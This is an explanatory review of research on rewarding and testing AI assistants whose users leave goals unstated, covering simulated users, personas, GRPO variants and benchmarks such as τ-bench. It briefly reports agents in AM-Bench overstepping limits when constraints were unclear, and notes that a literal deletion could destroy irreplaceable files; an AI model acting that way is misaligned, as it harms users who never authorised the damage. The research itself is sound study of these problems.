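# Rewarding and Testing AI Assistants When Users Do Not State Their Goals

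## Why a goal the user has not stated is hard to reward

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text. Users write requests in ordinary language, and many are underspecified, meaning they leave out information the assistant needs to satisfy the user. What the user wants from the conversation is then a hidden goal. Even if the user knows the goal, the assistant has only the words typed so far.

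Developers improve an assistant largely by scoring its replies and adjusting the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This works reasonably well when a request is complete, because anyone can compare the reply with the request. An underspecified request does not give the scorer enough to judge the reply against. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) attribute assistants' habit of answering at once to established training methods that reward the single immediate reply, which gives a model little reason to find out what the user wants. Researchers have therefore begun to train assistants in whole conversations with a simulated user, a language model that plays the user and has a goal the assistant cannot see.

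### Three kinds of unstated goal

In the simplest case, the user knows a detail but leaves it out. In an example from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), the user types "Let's make a 35-min playlist" but already wants 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 of Maroon 5. If the assistant asks which artists, the user can answer immediately.

Other requirements go unsaid because nobody would think to mention them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, give the instruction "Delete old documents to free up space". The user assumes the assistant will spare active projects and files without a backup. An assistant that removes the largest old files has followed the instruction literally but may have destroyed irreplaceable work. To avoid this, it must first notice that there is something to check. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter ran 16 models through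 205 such scenarios, and the best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of them. This figure is a poor guide to everyday failure rates because they kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents (assistants that carry out actions with software tools), separates missing goals from missing constraints. Agents left tasks unfinished when goals were unclear and overstepped limits when constraints were unclear, and they seldom asked for clarification.

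Sometimes the user has not yet worked out what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who requests a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the formal draft without knowing why, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what tone, and the user cannot say. The user finds a highly emotional version too much and a cooler one too distant, and realises only after several more turns that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained. The user could not answer a question about a preference they had not yet formed, but they could react to drafts. The paper treats unformed goals as a training problem of their own.

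### How training with rewards works

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method for chat assistants, developers fit the scoring procedure to people's judgements of replies.

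One reply cannot show whether a question was worth asking, so researchers have the assistant talk with a simulated user, itself a language model, until the simulated user ends the conversation or it reaches a set limit. One complete simulated conversation is called a rollout. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) set the limit at five exchanges, which covers 91% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats between people and language models. A judge, also a language model, then scores the rollout against written criteria. A score for the whole conversation is called a trajectory score, and a score for a single assistant message is called a turn reward. Suh and colleagues compute the trajectory score by averaging the scores of two judges, each of which gives a whole number from 0 to 10.

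This work often uses two training algorithms. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of replies to the same point in a conversation, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Wu and colleagues obtain their pairs by ranking alternative replies at each turn. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Suh and colleagues use, runs several rollouts of one task and compares each score with the group's mean. If four rollouts score 8, 6, 6 and 4, the mean is 6, so GRPO makes the replies in the first rollout more likely and those in the last less likely, and makes no adjustment for the middle two.

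### What the assistant receives and what the scorer receives

Write g for the hidden goal and hₜ for everything in the conversation up to the user's message number t. The assistant chooses its reply aₜ from hₜ alone:

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

The policy π is the assistant's rule for choosing replies. After the conversation ends, the scorer receives the full conversation τ and the user's goal g, and returns a score R(τ, g). Training searches for the policy with the highest expected score, E[R(τ, g)], over users' goals and the conversations that follow.

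In Suh and colleagues' version, a language model summarises what a real WildChat user was trying to achieve. The simulated user acts on that summary and the judges use it when scoring, but the assistant never sees it. Without the summary, a judge would know no more about the goal than the assistant does and could reward only what looks plausible.

Users with different goals can send the same opening message, so no single reply is best for all of them, and the assistant has to weigh how probable each goal is. Adding up separate scores for each reply does not help either. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an engaging article. An assistant may draft a good introduction and a good conclusion, each of which earns a high score, and still produce an incoherent article.

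An older description of the same situation is the assistance game, in which a human and an assistant act in a shared environment and receive the same reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write that reward as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the environment, aᴴ and aᴿ are the two players' actions, and θ encodes the goal. In a programming task, θ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass. Only the human knows θ at the start, and the assistant must infer it from the history of states and actions. Both players aim for the highest expected value of

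Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because the reward depends on θ and not on the human's opinion of the assistant, misleading the human earns nothing, while learning about θ pays. If the human's behaviour is fixed, as it is when a simulated user stands in, the assistant faces what mathematicians call a partially observable Markov decision process: a series of choices in which it never has the full state in view.

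An assistant can be hard to train even when the problem is described correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses as goals. The assistant gained a point for each correct block action and lost a point for each wrong one. When trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it built 0.0% of the goal house in the basic version and 7.2% after tuning. Most of its placements early in training were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Even an action that was right on average sometimes lost a point. The researchers' own method, which adds separate predictions of rewards and of the human's actions, raised the assistant's share to 27%. With this assistant, the simulated human needed 158 actions, down from 200 alone. Human participants also needed significantly fewer actions with it than they did alone.

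### Guess or ask: a hotel in Lisbon

Suppose a user types "Book me a hotel in Lisbon for Friday". The user may want a guesthouse in the old town, with probability 0.6, or a business hotel near the airport, with probability 0.4. The assistant scores 1 for booking the right type and 0 for the wrong one. Asking the user a question subtracts c from the score, to account for the user's time and patience.

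| Assistant's first move | Expected score on the immediate reply | Expected score on the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Book the guesthouse | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask which type, then book | 0 | 1 − c |

If the reward depends only on the immediate reply, asking a question earns nothing because no booking exists yet, so training will eliminate the question however small the deduction c for asking. If the reward depends on the whole conversation, asking is better than guessing whenever 1 − c exceeds 0.6. This means c must be below 0.4, which is the probability that the guess is wrong. If 95% of users wanted the guesthouse, a question would be worth asking only if c were below 0.05.

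This assumes that the user can answer. If only a fraction q of users know which type they want, and the assistant guesses for the rest, asking earns q + 0.6(1 − q) − c. Asking then beats guessing only when the penalty c is below 0.4q. For the essay writer who could not name a tone, q is 0, so asking only lowers the reward. Asking is more worthwhile in the deletion example, because a wrong action does damage. If a wrong action scores −L instead of 0, guessing earns 0.6 − 0.4L, and asking a user who can answer is better whenever c is below 0.4(1 + L). With L = 4, that threshold is 2, twice the value of the finished task.

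All the rollouts in a GRPO group share one task and therefore one hidden goal, so the group's reward for asking depends on what that goal is. Suppose c = 0.1, and half the rollouts in a group ask while the other half book the guesthouse. When the goal is the guesthouse, the guesses score 1 and the questions 0.9, so asking is 0.05 below the mean. When the goal is the airport hotel, the guesses score 0 and asking is 0.45 above the mean. If 60% of groups have the guesthouse as the goal and 40% the airport hotel, the average advantage of asking is 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15. An assistant trained only on tasks where the user wants the guesthouse would learn never to ask.

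The usual form of GRPO also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation. In this example, that gives the small loss and the large gain the same size, 1. The average becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so training pushes the assistant towards guessing even though the reward is based on the whole conversation.

### When a complete request arrives in pieces

In a paper first circulated in 2025, Laban and colleagues measured how well models perform when users supply missing details late. They took complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces called "shards". In one arithmetic problem, the user first says that a friend has sold his home and asks how much profit he made. The user gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in later messages. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one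 that best fits the conversation.

The experiment covered Python code, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, table captions and summaries. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models with about 100 instructions per task. They ran each instruction ten times in each of three conditions: the original text in one message, all the shards in one message as a bullet list, and the shards spread over a conversation.

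Every model did worse in conversation, with an average relative loss of 39% compared with the original text. On database queries, GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 out of 100. Rewording explains little of the loss, since models kept 95.1% of their original performance when given the bullet list. The models could also still do the tasks, since their good runs (the 90th percentile of the ten) declined by only 16%. However, the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

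Laban and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to models answering early. A model fills in the missing details with assumptions, proposes a full solution and then keeps relying on it after the user has supplied the real details. Telling the model in its instructions that the conversation would probably be underspecified raised scores by about one point out of 100. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages produced the effect.

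The scoring was lenient because it credited the best answer a model gave at any turn. The simulated user also made the task easier by supplying the remaining details whether or not the assistant asked for them, so the experiment does not measure whether asking helps. It shows that models struggle even when they receive every missing detail without asking. This finding covers only the first kind of unstated goal, in tasks with an analytical solution. Laban and colleagues call the experiment a controlled stress test and expect losses with real users to be larger. The experiment included no real users, but their expectation is plausible because real users change their minds and give up.

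Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and to between 10% and 20% for some models on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison in September with 627 instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score of the final answer fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. These are absolute differences, so they are not directly comparable with the 39%. The loss for GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the test, was a little under a third smaller than GPT-4o's.

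Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own premature answers explain the loss. They replayed the users' messages from finished conversations, replaced each of the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and let the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose by 0.223 on tool calls but fell by 0.133 on code, presumably because some early drafts are worth keeping. Premature answers therefore account for only part of the loss.

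In *Found in Conversation* (2026), untrained models performed at least 31% worse when arithmetic problems arrived in pieces. Training closed between 75% and 100% of the gap, but it made the smallest model worse at answering complete requests.

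## Building a simulated user from a persona and a hidden goal

Laban and colleagues' simulated user reveals every missing detail without being asked, so training with it would teach an assistant nothing about when to ask. A simulated user for training needs instructions on what to hold back and what the assistant must do to get it. The quickest way to build one is to make a role-played simulator, in which a researcher writes the instructions and a general language model acts them out.

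### What the instructions contain

The simulated user's instructions start with the hidden goal, split into items that a judge can check one at a time. The persona comes next and describes the user's traits and habits. A separate entry should list what the user knows, because people often want things without knowing the facts an assistant asks about. For example, a first-time visitor to Lisbon may want to stay somewhere old and quiet but not know enough to choose between the districts of Alfama and Graça.

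A disclosure rule then sets when the simulated user may reveal part of its goal. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict rule to test an assistant that asks people about their taste in films. The simulated user has a profile with labelled entries for genre, humour, directors and so on. It answers each question from the profile and replies "I don't know" if the answer isn't there.

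The reply "I don't know" is ambiguous. Montazeralghaem and colleagues record it as "No Preference", assuming that a user whose profile lacks an answer has no preference. This is reasonable for films, but a hotel guest who "doesn't know" about breakfast may be indifferent, may not have thought about it yet, or may have a preference that the researcher forgot to write down. An assistant can choose for an indifferent guest but might need to show some options to one who hasn't thought about it yet. It is safer to give the simulated user two replies, "I don't mind" and "I don't know", and to specify when each applies.

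The set-up also needs a record of what the user has revealed. In the film test, the record holds each question and its answer, and the assistant reads it before asking the next question. Storing the questions as well as the answers helped the assistant avoid repeating itself. This raised the scores of an assistant trained to ask good questions but lowered those of an untrained one, whose new questions revealed little.

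Finally, the conversation needs a limit, because otherwise an assistant could succeed by asking every question it can think of. The film test stops after ten questions, or earlier if the record matches the full profile.

### A card for the Lisbon traveller

Here is a complete card for the user who typed "Book me a hotel in Lisbon for Friday". The assistant sees only this opening message, while the simulated user and the judge see the whole card.

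| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Opening message | "Book me a hotel in Lisbon for Friday" |
| Hidden goal | 1. A guesthouse in the old town. 2. At most €110 for the night. 3. A lift or a ground-floor room. 4. Check-in after 22:00. |
| Persona | Ruth, 58, a retired bus driver from Leeds, travelling alone. She has a bad knee. She writes short, blunt messages. |
| What she knows | Her budget and her arrival time. She has never been to Lisbon and does not know its districts. |
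| Disclosure rule | Reveal one item per message, and only if the assistant asks about it or proposes a hotel that conflicts with it. |
| Questions outside the goal | Breakfast, bed size or view: "I don't mind." Anything else: "I don't know." |
| Record | Items revealed so far: none. Update after each message. |
| Ending | Stop when the assistant books a hotel, or after five exchanges. |

Colin has the same hidden goal as Ruth, but he hates committing himself. When the assistant asks where in the city the user would like to stay, Ruth answers, "Old town. A guesthouse, not a chain." Colin answers, "Oh, I'm easy, somewhere pleasant." The assistant has learned nothing from Colin, so it must ask something narrower, such as whether he would prefer a guesthouse in the old town or a hotel near the airport. He replies, "The old town one, probably."

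This changes when asking is worthwhile. In the simplified version of the example, where only the type of hotel counts, asking Ruth is worthwhile when the penalty c for a question is below 0.4, as before. Colin needs two questions, so asking him gives a reward of 1 − 2c and is worthwhile only when c is below 0.2. An assistant trained only with users like Ruth would never need a narrower second question, so it would have no chance to learn to ask one.

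Colin's card also needs to state how many times he may dodge a question. Otherwise his evasiveness conflicts with the disclosure rule, and the language model may resolve the conflict differently in each rollout.

### PB-GRPO: 128 personas and 32 hidden preferences

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PB-GRPO*, built a library of simulated users at Amazon. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 expand short character profiles from the PersonaChat dataset. The 128 training personas cover 32 types of hidden preference, such as wanting practical advice or someone to listen. Each type has four personas, who differ in situation and manner. They used another 100 personas only for testing.

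One training persona is Yining Luo, a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She begins by saying she feels worn out. Her hidden preference is for attentive listening without advice or comparison. Her card describes how she reacts instead of giving a disclosure rule. She opens up if the assistant acknowledges the pressure she is under, but gives shorter answers and withdraws if it offers advice or mentions successful designers. The assistant has to infer her preference from these reactions.

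Claude Sonnet 4 also plays the users, for up to eight rounds, and acts as the judge. The judge sees the hidden preference and scores the conversation from 0 to 1, taking earlier mistakes and recoveries into account. A conversation succeeds if it scores above 0.70. The assistant, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, sees the persona but not the preference. A deployed assistant would not have the persona. The assistant also appears to see the user's situation, and Yining's already includes her wish to talk "rather than another list of things to do better", so the preference is barely hidden, at least in her case.

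The training step modifies GRPO. With only a few rollouts per task, the standard deviation by which standard GRPO divides is a noisy estimate. Preference-batched GRPO keeps the task's own mean but calculates the spread over a bucket, meaning all the tasks whose users share a hidden preference:

A = (r − m) / (s + ε), where s = √( Σ(r − m)² / N )

Here r is a rollout's score, m is the mean score for its task, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The sum runs over all N rollouts in the bucket, and A, the advantage, sets how strongly training reinforces the rollout.

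Suppose a bucket holds two personas with four rollouts each. Rollouts with a patient user score 0.82, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.78, and rollouts with a touchy user score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Standard GRPO gives the best rollout in each group the same advantage, 1.41, although the patient user's scores are so close that the judge's inconsistency might explain the differences. PB-GRPO divides by the pooled spread, 0.15, so the patient user's best rollout gets an advantage of 0.13 and the touchy user's best rollout gets 2.0.

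Even with this pooling, training would still favour guessing in the Lisbon example. Users who want the guesthouse and users who want the airport hotel have different hidden goals, so they fall into separate buckets. The average advantage of asking therefore stays at −0.2. If one spread covered both goals, it would be about 0.29 and the average advantage of asking would be +0.5. Sorting users by preference makes the scale steadier, but it also separates users whose different goals make it useful to ask.

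Wang and colleagues compared their method with standard GRPO and with REINFORCE++, an algorithm that normalises scores across the whole batch.

| Training method | Scores used to set the scale | Highest score | Successful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | The whole batch | 0.51 | 38.5% |
| Standard GRPO | One task | 0.86 | 54.6% |
| PB-GRPO | All tasks with the same hidden preference | 0.97 | 63.8% |

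The methods ranked in the same order on training scores when training was doubled to 400 steps. The gain of nine percentage points over standard GRPO is promising but preliminary, because it comes from one training run per method. There was also no run with personas sorted into buckets at random, which would show whether shared preferences matter or any larger group would work as well. The test personas were new, but the same language model played the users and judged the results in both training and testing, and no people checked its scores.

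### How much the persona changes the outcome

In *DRIFT-BENCH*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested existing agents while varying the simulated user's persona. They took solvable tasks involving operating systems, databases and online services, and introduced a fault into each request. For example, one request was for the number of times Brazil scored "during the game", without the date needed to identify the game. The agent could question the simulated user, who knew both the original and the faulty request.

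The five personas are based on a psychological classification of how people make decisions. The rational user is a methodical financial analyst, the intuitive user is a designer who trusts her instincts, and the dependent user is a junior accountant who looks to others for guidance. The avoidant user is a marketing coordinator who keeps his options open, and the spontaneous user is an impulsive social media manager. All five must stay in character, steer the agent towards the original request, and add nothing to it.

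| Persona | Average success, seven models | GPT-5.2 | GLM-4.7 | Llama-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | 70.1% | 67.6% | 77.5% | 68.3% |
| Intuitive | 69.8% | 63.9% | 85.3% | 48.7% |
| Rational | 67.3% | 60.7% | 79.2% | 52.8% |
| Dependent | 65.1% | 53.4% | 82.7% | 54.2% |
| Avoidant | 56.6% | 59.6% | 60.6% | 41.8% |

The avoidant user was the hardest on average, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the dependent user, even though Bao and colleagues call the avoidant user the hardest for every model. The dependent user responds to a question by asking the agent what it thinks would work best, which may be harder for some models to handle than vagueness. Llama-4's success rate differed by 26 points between the spontaneous and avoidant users, so testing it with a single persona could give a badly misleading result.

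These figures are success rates when the agent may ask questions, and there are no matching figures for each persona when it may not. But the persona affects only the replies to questions, so if all five personas faced the same tasks, the differences between their success rates would also be differences in how much asking helped.

The effect of letting models ask questions also depended on the task. On operating-system and database tasks with missing details, it raised success by about 20 percentage points on average. On online-service tasks, it sharply lowered some models' success. When the request contained an irrelevant distraction, Gemini-2.5-Flash fell from 51.0% to 1.8%, while GPT-5.2 hardly changed. In the failures that Bao and colleagues examined, a model began to produce malformed commands or gave up at the first technical error, in one case without having asked anything, and a cooperative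 user cannot fix such problems.

Two people read 198 sampled replies and identified the intended persona in 87% and 81% of them. They had the most trouble with the intuitive persona. The personas are therefore recognisable, but this does not establish that real avoidant people write like the avoidant persona.

### Traits that a generic persona leaves out

A detailed persona can still lack the one trait that determines how the user would respond. Suppose the assistant offers Ruth a top-floor room without a lift for €80. Whether she accepts depends on her bad knee, not her age, former job or home town. If the persona doesn't mention the knee, the language model playing Ruth would have to make up an answer, and might make up a different one in the next rollout.

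*Is He Extroverted?* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies how often this gap arises, using 300 questions from the sitcoms *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office* in which one character must choose, such as "Would you form a band with me?" Annotators knew the preceding dialogue, the character's age and gender, and the speakers' relationship. They listed up to five further traits that would influence the answer. The final lists averaged 3.5 traits per question, so the basic description was rarely enough.

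Personality made up 29% of the missing traits, details of the relationship 25% and tastes 19%. Background attributes such as income or occupation, which personas usually list, made up only 6%. The annotators already had age and gender, so these could not count as missing, and the 6% somewhat understates what demographic facts contribute.

Language models can help find the gaps, with supervision. Qwen3-32B, the model closest to the annotators, found 58% of the traits they listed, and 41% of its suggestions matched theirs. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since the annotators' own lists overlapped by only 59%. But the models also consistently gave too little attention to relationships, which made up only 5% of GPT-4.1's suggestions, and every model named the character's goals far more often than people did. A researcher who uses a model to draft the cards should therefore check by hand what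 the user owes to or fears from the other people in the situation.

Su and colleagues leave to future work whether filling the gaps makes simulated users more faithful. Based on their argument, the writer of a card could still start with the questions the assistant is likely to ask, decide which trait determines each answer, and put those traits on the card before adding hobbies and a home town.

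### What a thousand personas added

If single personas are incomplete, using many of them might compensate. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* with proactive assistants, which offer reminders and suggestions before the user asks. The user doesn't state when an interruption is welcome or how much the assistant may do without permission.

GPT-4.1 wrote a week of activities for each of 1,000 adult personas sampled from a synthetic collection based on US census statistics. At points during the week, an assistant made a proposal, and the simulated user judged it, explained the judgment, and described a better proposal. Unlike the Lisbon card, these profiles contain no hidden goal written in advance. The preferences come from the simulated user's reactions, which became about 100,000 training examples.

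Xuan and colleagues used the examples to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model both to reply and to identify which kind of preference was involved, such as timing or tone. Its decisions to speak or stay silent matched those of the simulated users 82% of the time, up from 14% before training. A version trained only on the preferred replies reached 39%, so learning to identify the preference helped much more than imitation alone, at least with simulated users.

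Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of personas from 10 to 100. Going from 100 to 1,000 brought no overall gain, and timing and rated quality got slightly worse. Xuan and colleagues suspect that the later personas mostly repeated preferences already in the data. Their sample closely matched the census-based collection, with every category within three percentage points, but demographic variety does not guarantee variety in what people want. Five people rated examples from the dataset and judged 67% usable, 25% borderline and 8% unusable.

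Changing the language model behind the personas had a larger effect. The trained assistant scored 0.88 for timing with GPT-4.1 as the user, 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.40 with Llama-3.1-70B. Even a thousand personas will share the same habits if one model plays them all.

The researchers also showed 34 people pairs of replies to everyday situations, one from the personalised assistant and one from a non-personalised baseline. Participants preferred the personalised reply in 62% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. Xuan and colleagues treat this as descriptive evidence, not an estimate for the wider population. The preference is much smaller than the simulated gains, although the two measure different things.

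### Free replies or rule-bound replies

Wang and colleagues let the language model determine how and how quickly the simulated user reveals a preference. These users can hint, hesitate or turn cold, as people do, and an assistant can learn to read those signals. But the same question may draw out the whole goal in one rollout and nothing in the next. GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so it may reward an assistant because its simulated user happened to reveal more.

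If the simulated user's opening message is worded freely, it can reveal the goal before the assistant has said anything. Wang and colleagues generate new opening messages for each pass through the training data, which adds variety. Suppose someone did the same for the Lisbon traveller, and 30% of the new openings happened to mention the old town. An assistant that books the guesthouse when it sees this hint, and guesses otherwise, would score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. Its score would rise from 0.6 even though it had not become better at asking questions, so comparing it with an assistant whose users all sent the original message would be unfair.

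The film profiles avoid most of this. Every assistant that asks about genre should get the same answer, so differences in score come mainly from the questions. Montazeralghaem and colleagues compared the finished record with the true profile using ROUGE, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the assistant to ask better questions raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68. But a simulated user that only looks up answers never takes offence or gets bored, so an assistant can do well by reading out a questionnaire and might learn to treat real people the same way.

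How well strict rules work also depends on the language model that applies them. When Gemini simulated the film user from instructions alone, it sometimes failed to find answers that were in the profile. A much smaller model trained specifically to look up answers missed fewer, and assistants with the same training scored higher with it.

As a compromise, DRIFT-BENCH fixes the content of the replies and leaves the wording to the persona. In a stricter version, ordinary code would choose which item to reveal, and the language model would only recognise what the assistant is asking about and phrase the answer. Ruth and Colin would then differ in how they sound and how many questions they dodge, but neither could reveal the budget unprompted.

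Neither Wang and colleagues nor Montazeralghaem and colleagues tried both kinds of reply on the same tasks, so the size of the trade-off is unclear. The stricter design is safer for comparing assistants, because a difference in score is easier to trace to the assistant. It probably makes sense to include some simulated users with freer replies in training, since real users will not follow a disclosure rule.

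## Checking simulated users against people and training them on human conversations

The writer of Ruth's card guessed how a retired bus driver would answer an assistant. To check such guesses, researchers give people and simulated users the same tasks and compare the conversations. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared them on ten dimensions in four scenarios. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Simulation* that earlier comparisons of this kind focused on conversational habits and did not test whether an assistant's measured success depends on the simulator.

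Two studies of that question use the τ-bench benchmark, which tests customer-service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer with written instructions, and the agent uses database tools under company policies. A task succeeds only if the database ends in the expected state and the agent's replies contain the information the instructions ask for.

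### The User-Sim Index

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 adults living in the United States. Three people acted out each of the 165 tasks and rated the agent afterwards. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The User-Sim Index combines six scores. Four cover behaviour: communication style (such as length and politeness), information pattern (how much the customer reveals and how early), clarification (questions and expressions of doubt), and reaction (frustration, accusations and changes of plan). Each behaviour score averages several measures. For a measure m, with value M for the simulator and H for people, the agreement is

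Diceₘ = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. Doubling the smaller percentage, dividing it by the sum of the two, and multiplying by 100 gives a score of about 48 (100 × 30.6 / 64.3). Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7.

The fifth score concerns outcomes. Zhou and colleagues sort the N tasks into five bands of difficulty and compare the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people in each band. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks n in each band b:

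ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|

Opposite errors do not cancel in the ECE. If the agent's success rate is 10 points too high on half the tasks and 10 points too low on the rest, the overall rate is correct but the ECE is 0.10.

For the sixth score, Eval, people and the simulator rate the same conversations. Eval is 100 minus the average difference between their ratings, as a percentage of the scale. The index is the mean of all six:

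USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | ECE | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
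| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 0.339 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, but it scored almost 17 points below people. A more capable model can be a worse simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

The overall index can also be misleading. GPT-3.5-turbo ranks above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although GPT-3.5-turbo had the worst ECE of the 31 simulators and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best, equal to people's. An extra 0.1 of ECE lowers the index by only 1.7 points. ECE is therefore the first measure to check when estimating how often an agent will succeed with people.

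### Customers who are too easy to serve

In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it could not remember the order number, and later named the item, the order and the refund method in one message. The participant needed eight messages and GPT-4o needed three.

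The agent's success rate was 63.6% with people and higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. It was lower than with people when the simulator was any of four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human speech. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following the task instructions, since the models also scored poorly on the index.

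The human conversations may be more orderly than real ones because GPT-5 screened them and removed those it judged careless or out of character. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If the screening removed erratic customers more often than orderly ones, the true gap is larger than the reported one.

Better instructions did not close the gap between simulated users and people. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.29. The test used only one prompt and one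 model, so a better prompt may exist, but describing human behaviour to a language model does not reliably produce it.

### Generous ratings and a rule that misses quality

Simulated users often rate the conversation too, and a researcher may want to use those ratings as rewards. Zhou and colleagues closely examined GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was near the average for the models tested. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and its willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. Its overall score was higher than people's by 18% of the range.

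Simulated feedback was more positive than people's about how the conversation felt, but GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Zhou and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe simulated feedback as uniformly more positive, and subtracting the same amount from all of GPT-5.1's ratings would not correct them.

The benchmark's automatic rule also agreed poorly with people's judgments. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the rule to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. The association between the rule's results and people's judgments was 0.168, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. People's ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were almost the same for conversations that passed and those that failed.

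The disagreement does not show which judgment was right. A customer may leave satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong order, and auditors have found faulty tasks and scoring in this version of τ-bench. The rule also passes both completed tasks and correct refusals under company policy, though customers experience the two very differently. An assistant trained only on the rule would get no reward for making a conversation less tiresome.

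### How the gap varies between groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model that played the customer. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulator can therefore change the agent's success rate by almost nine percentage points, about as much as PB-GRPO gained over standard GRPO in its own tests.

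They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each person acted out four of 18 tasks. Three tasks came from each of six levels of difficulty, defined by how many times out of five GPT-4o completed the task when GPT-4o also played the customer. This selection made the average success rate with simulated customers 50%.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants, which is close to its average with simulated users, but the results differ much more at individual difficulty levels. On the hardest tasks, where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people. On moderately difficult tasks, where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded, it succeeded with only 39.0%. In the other countries, simulation also overestimated success on the easiest tasks.

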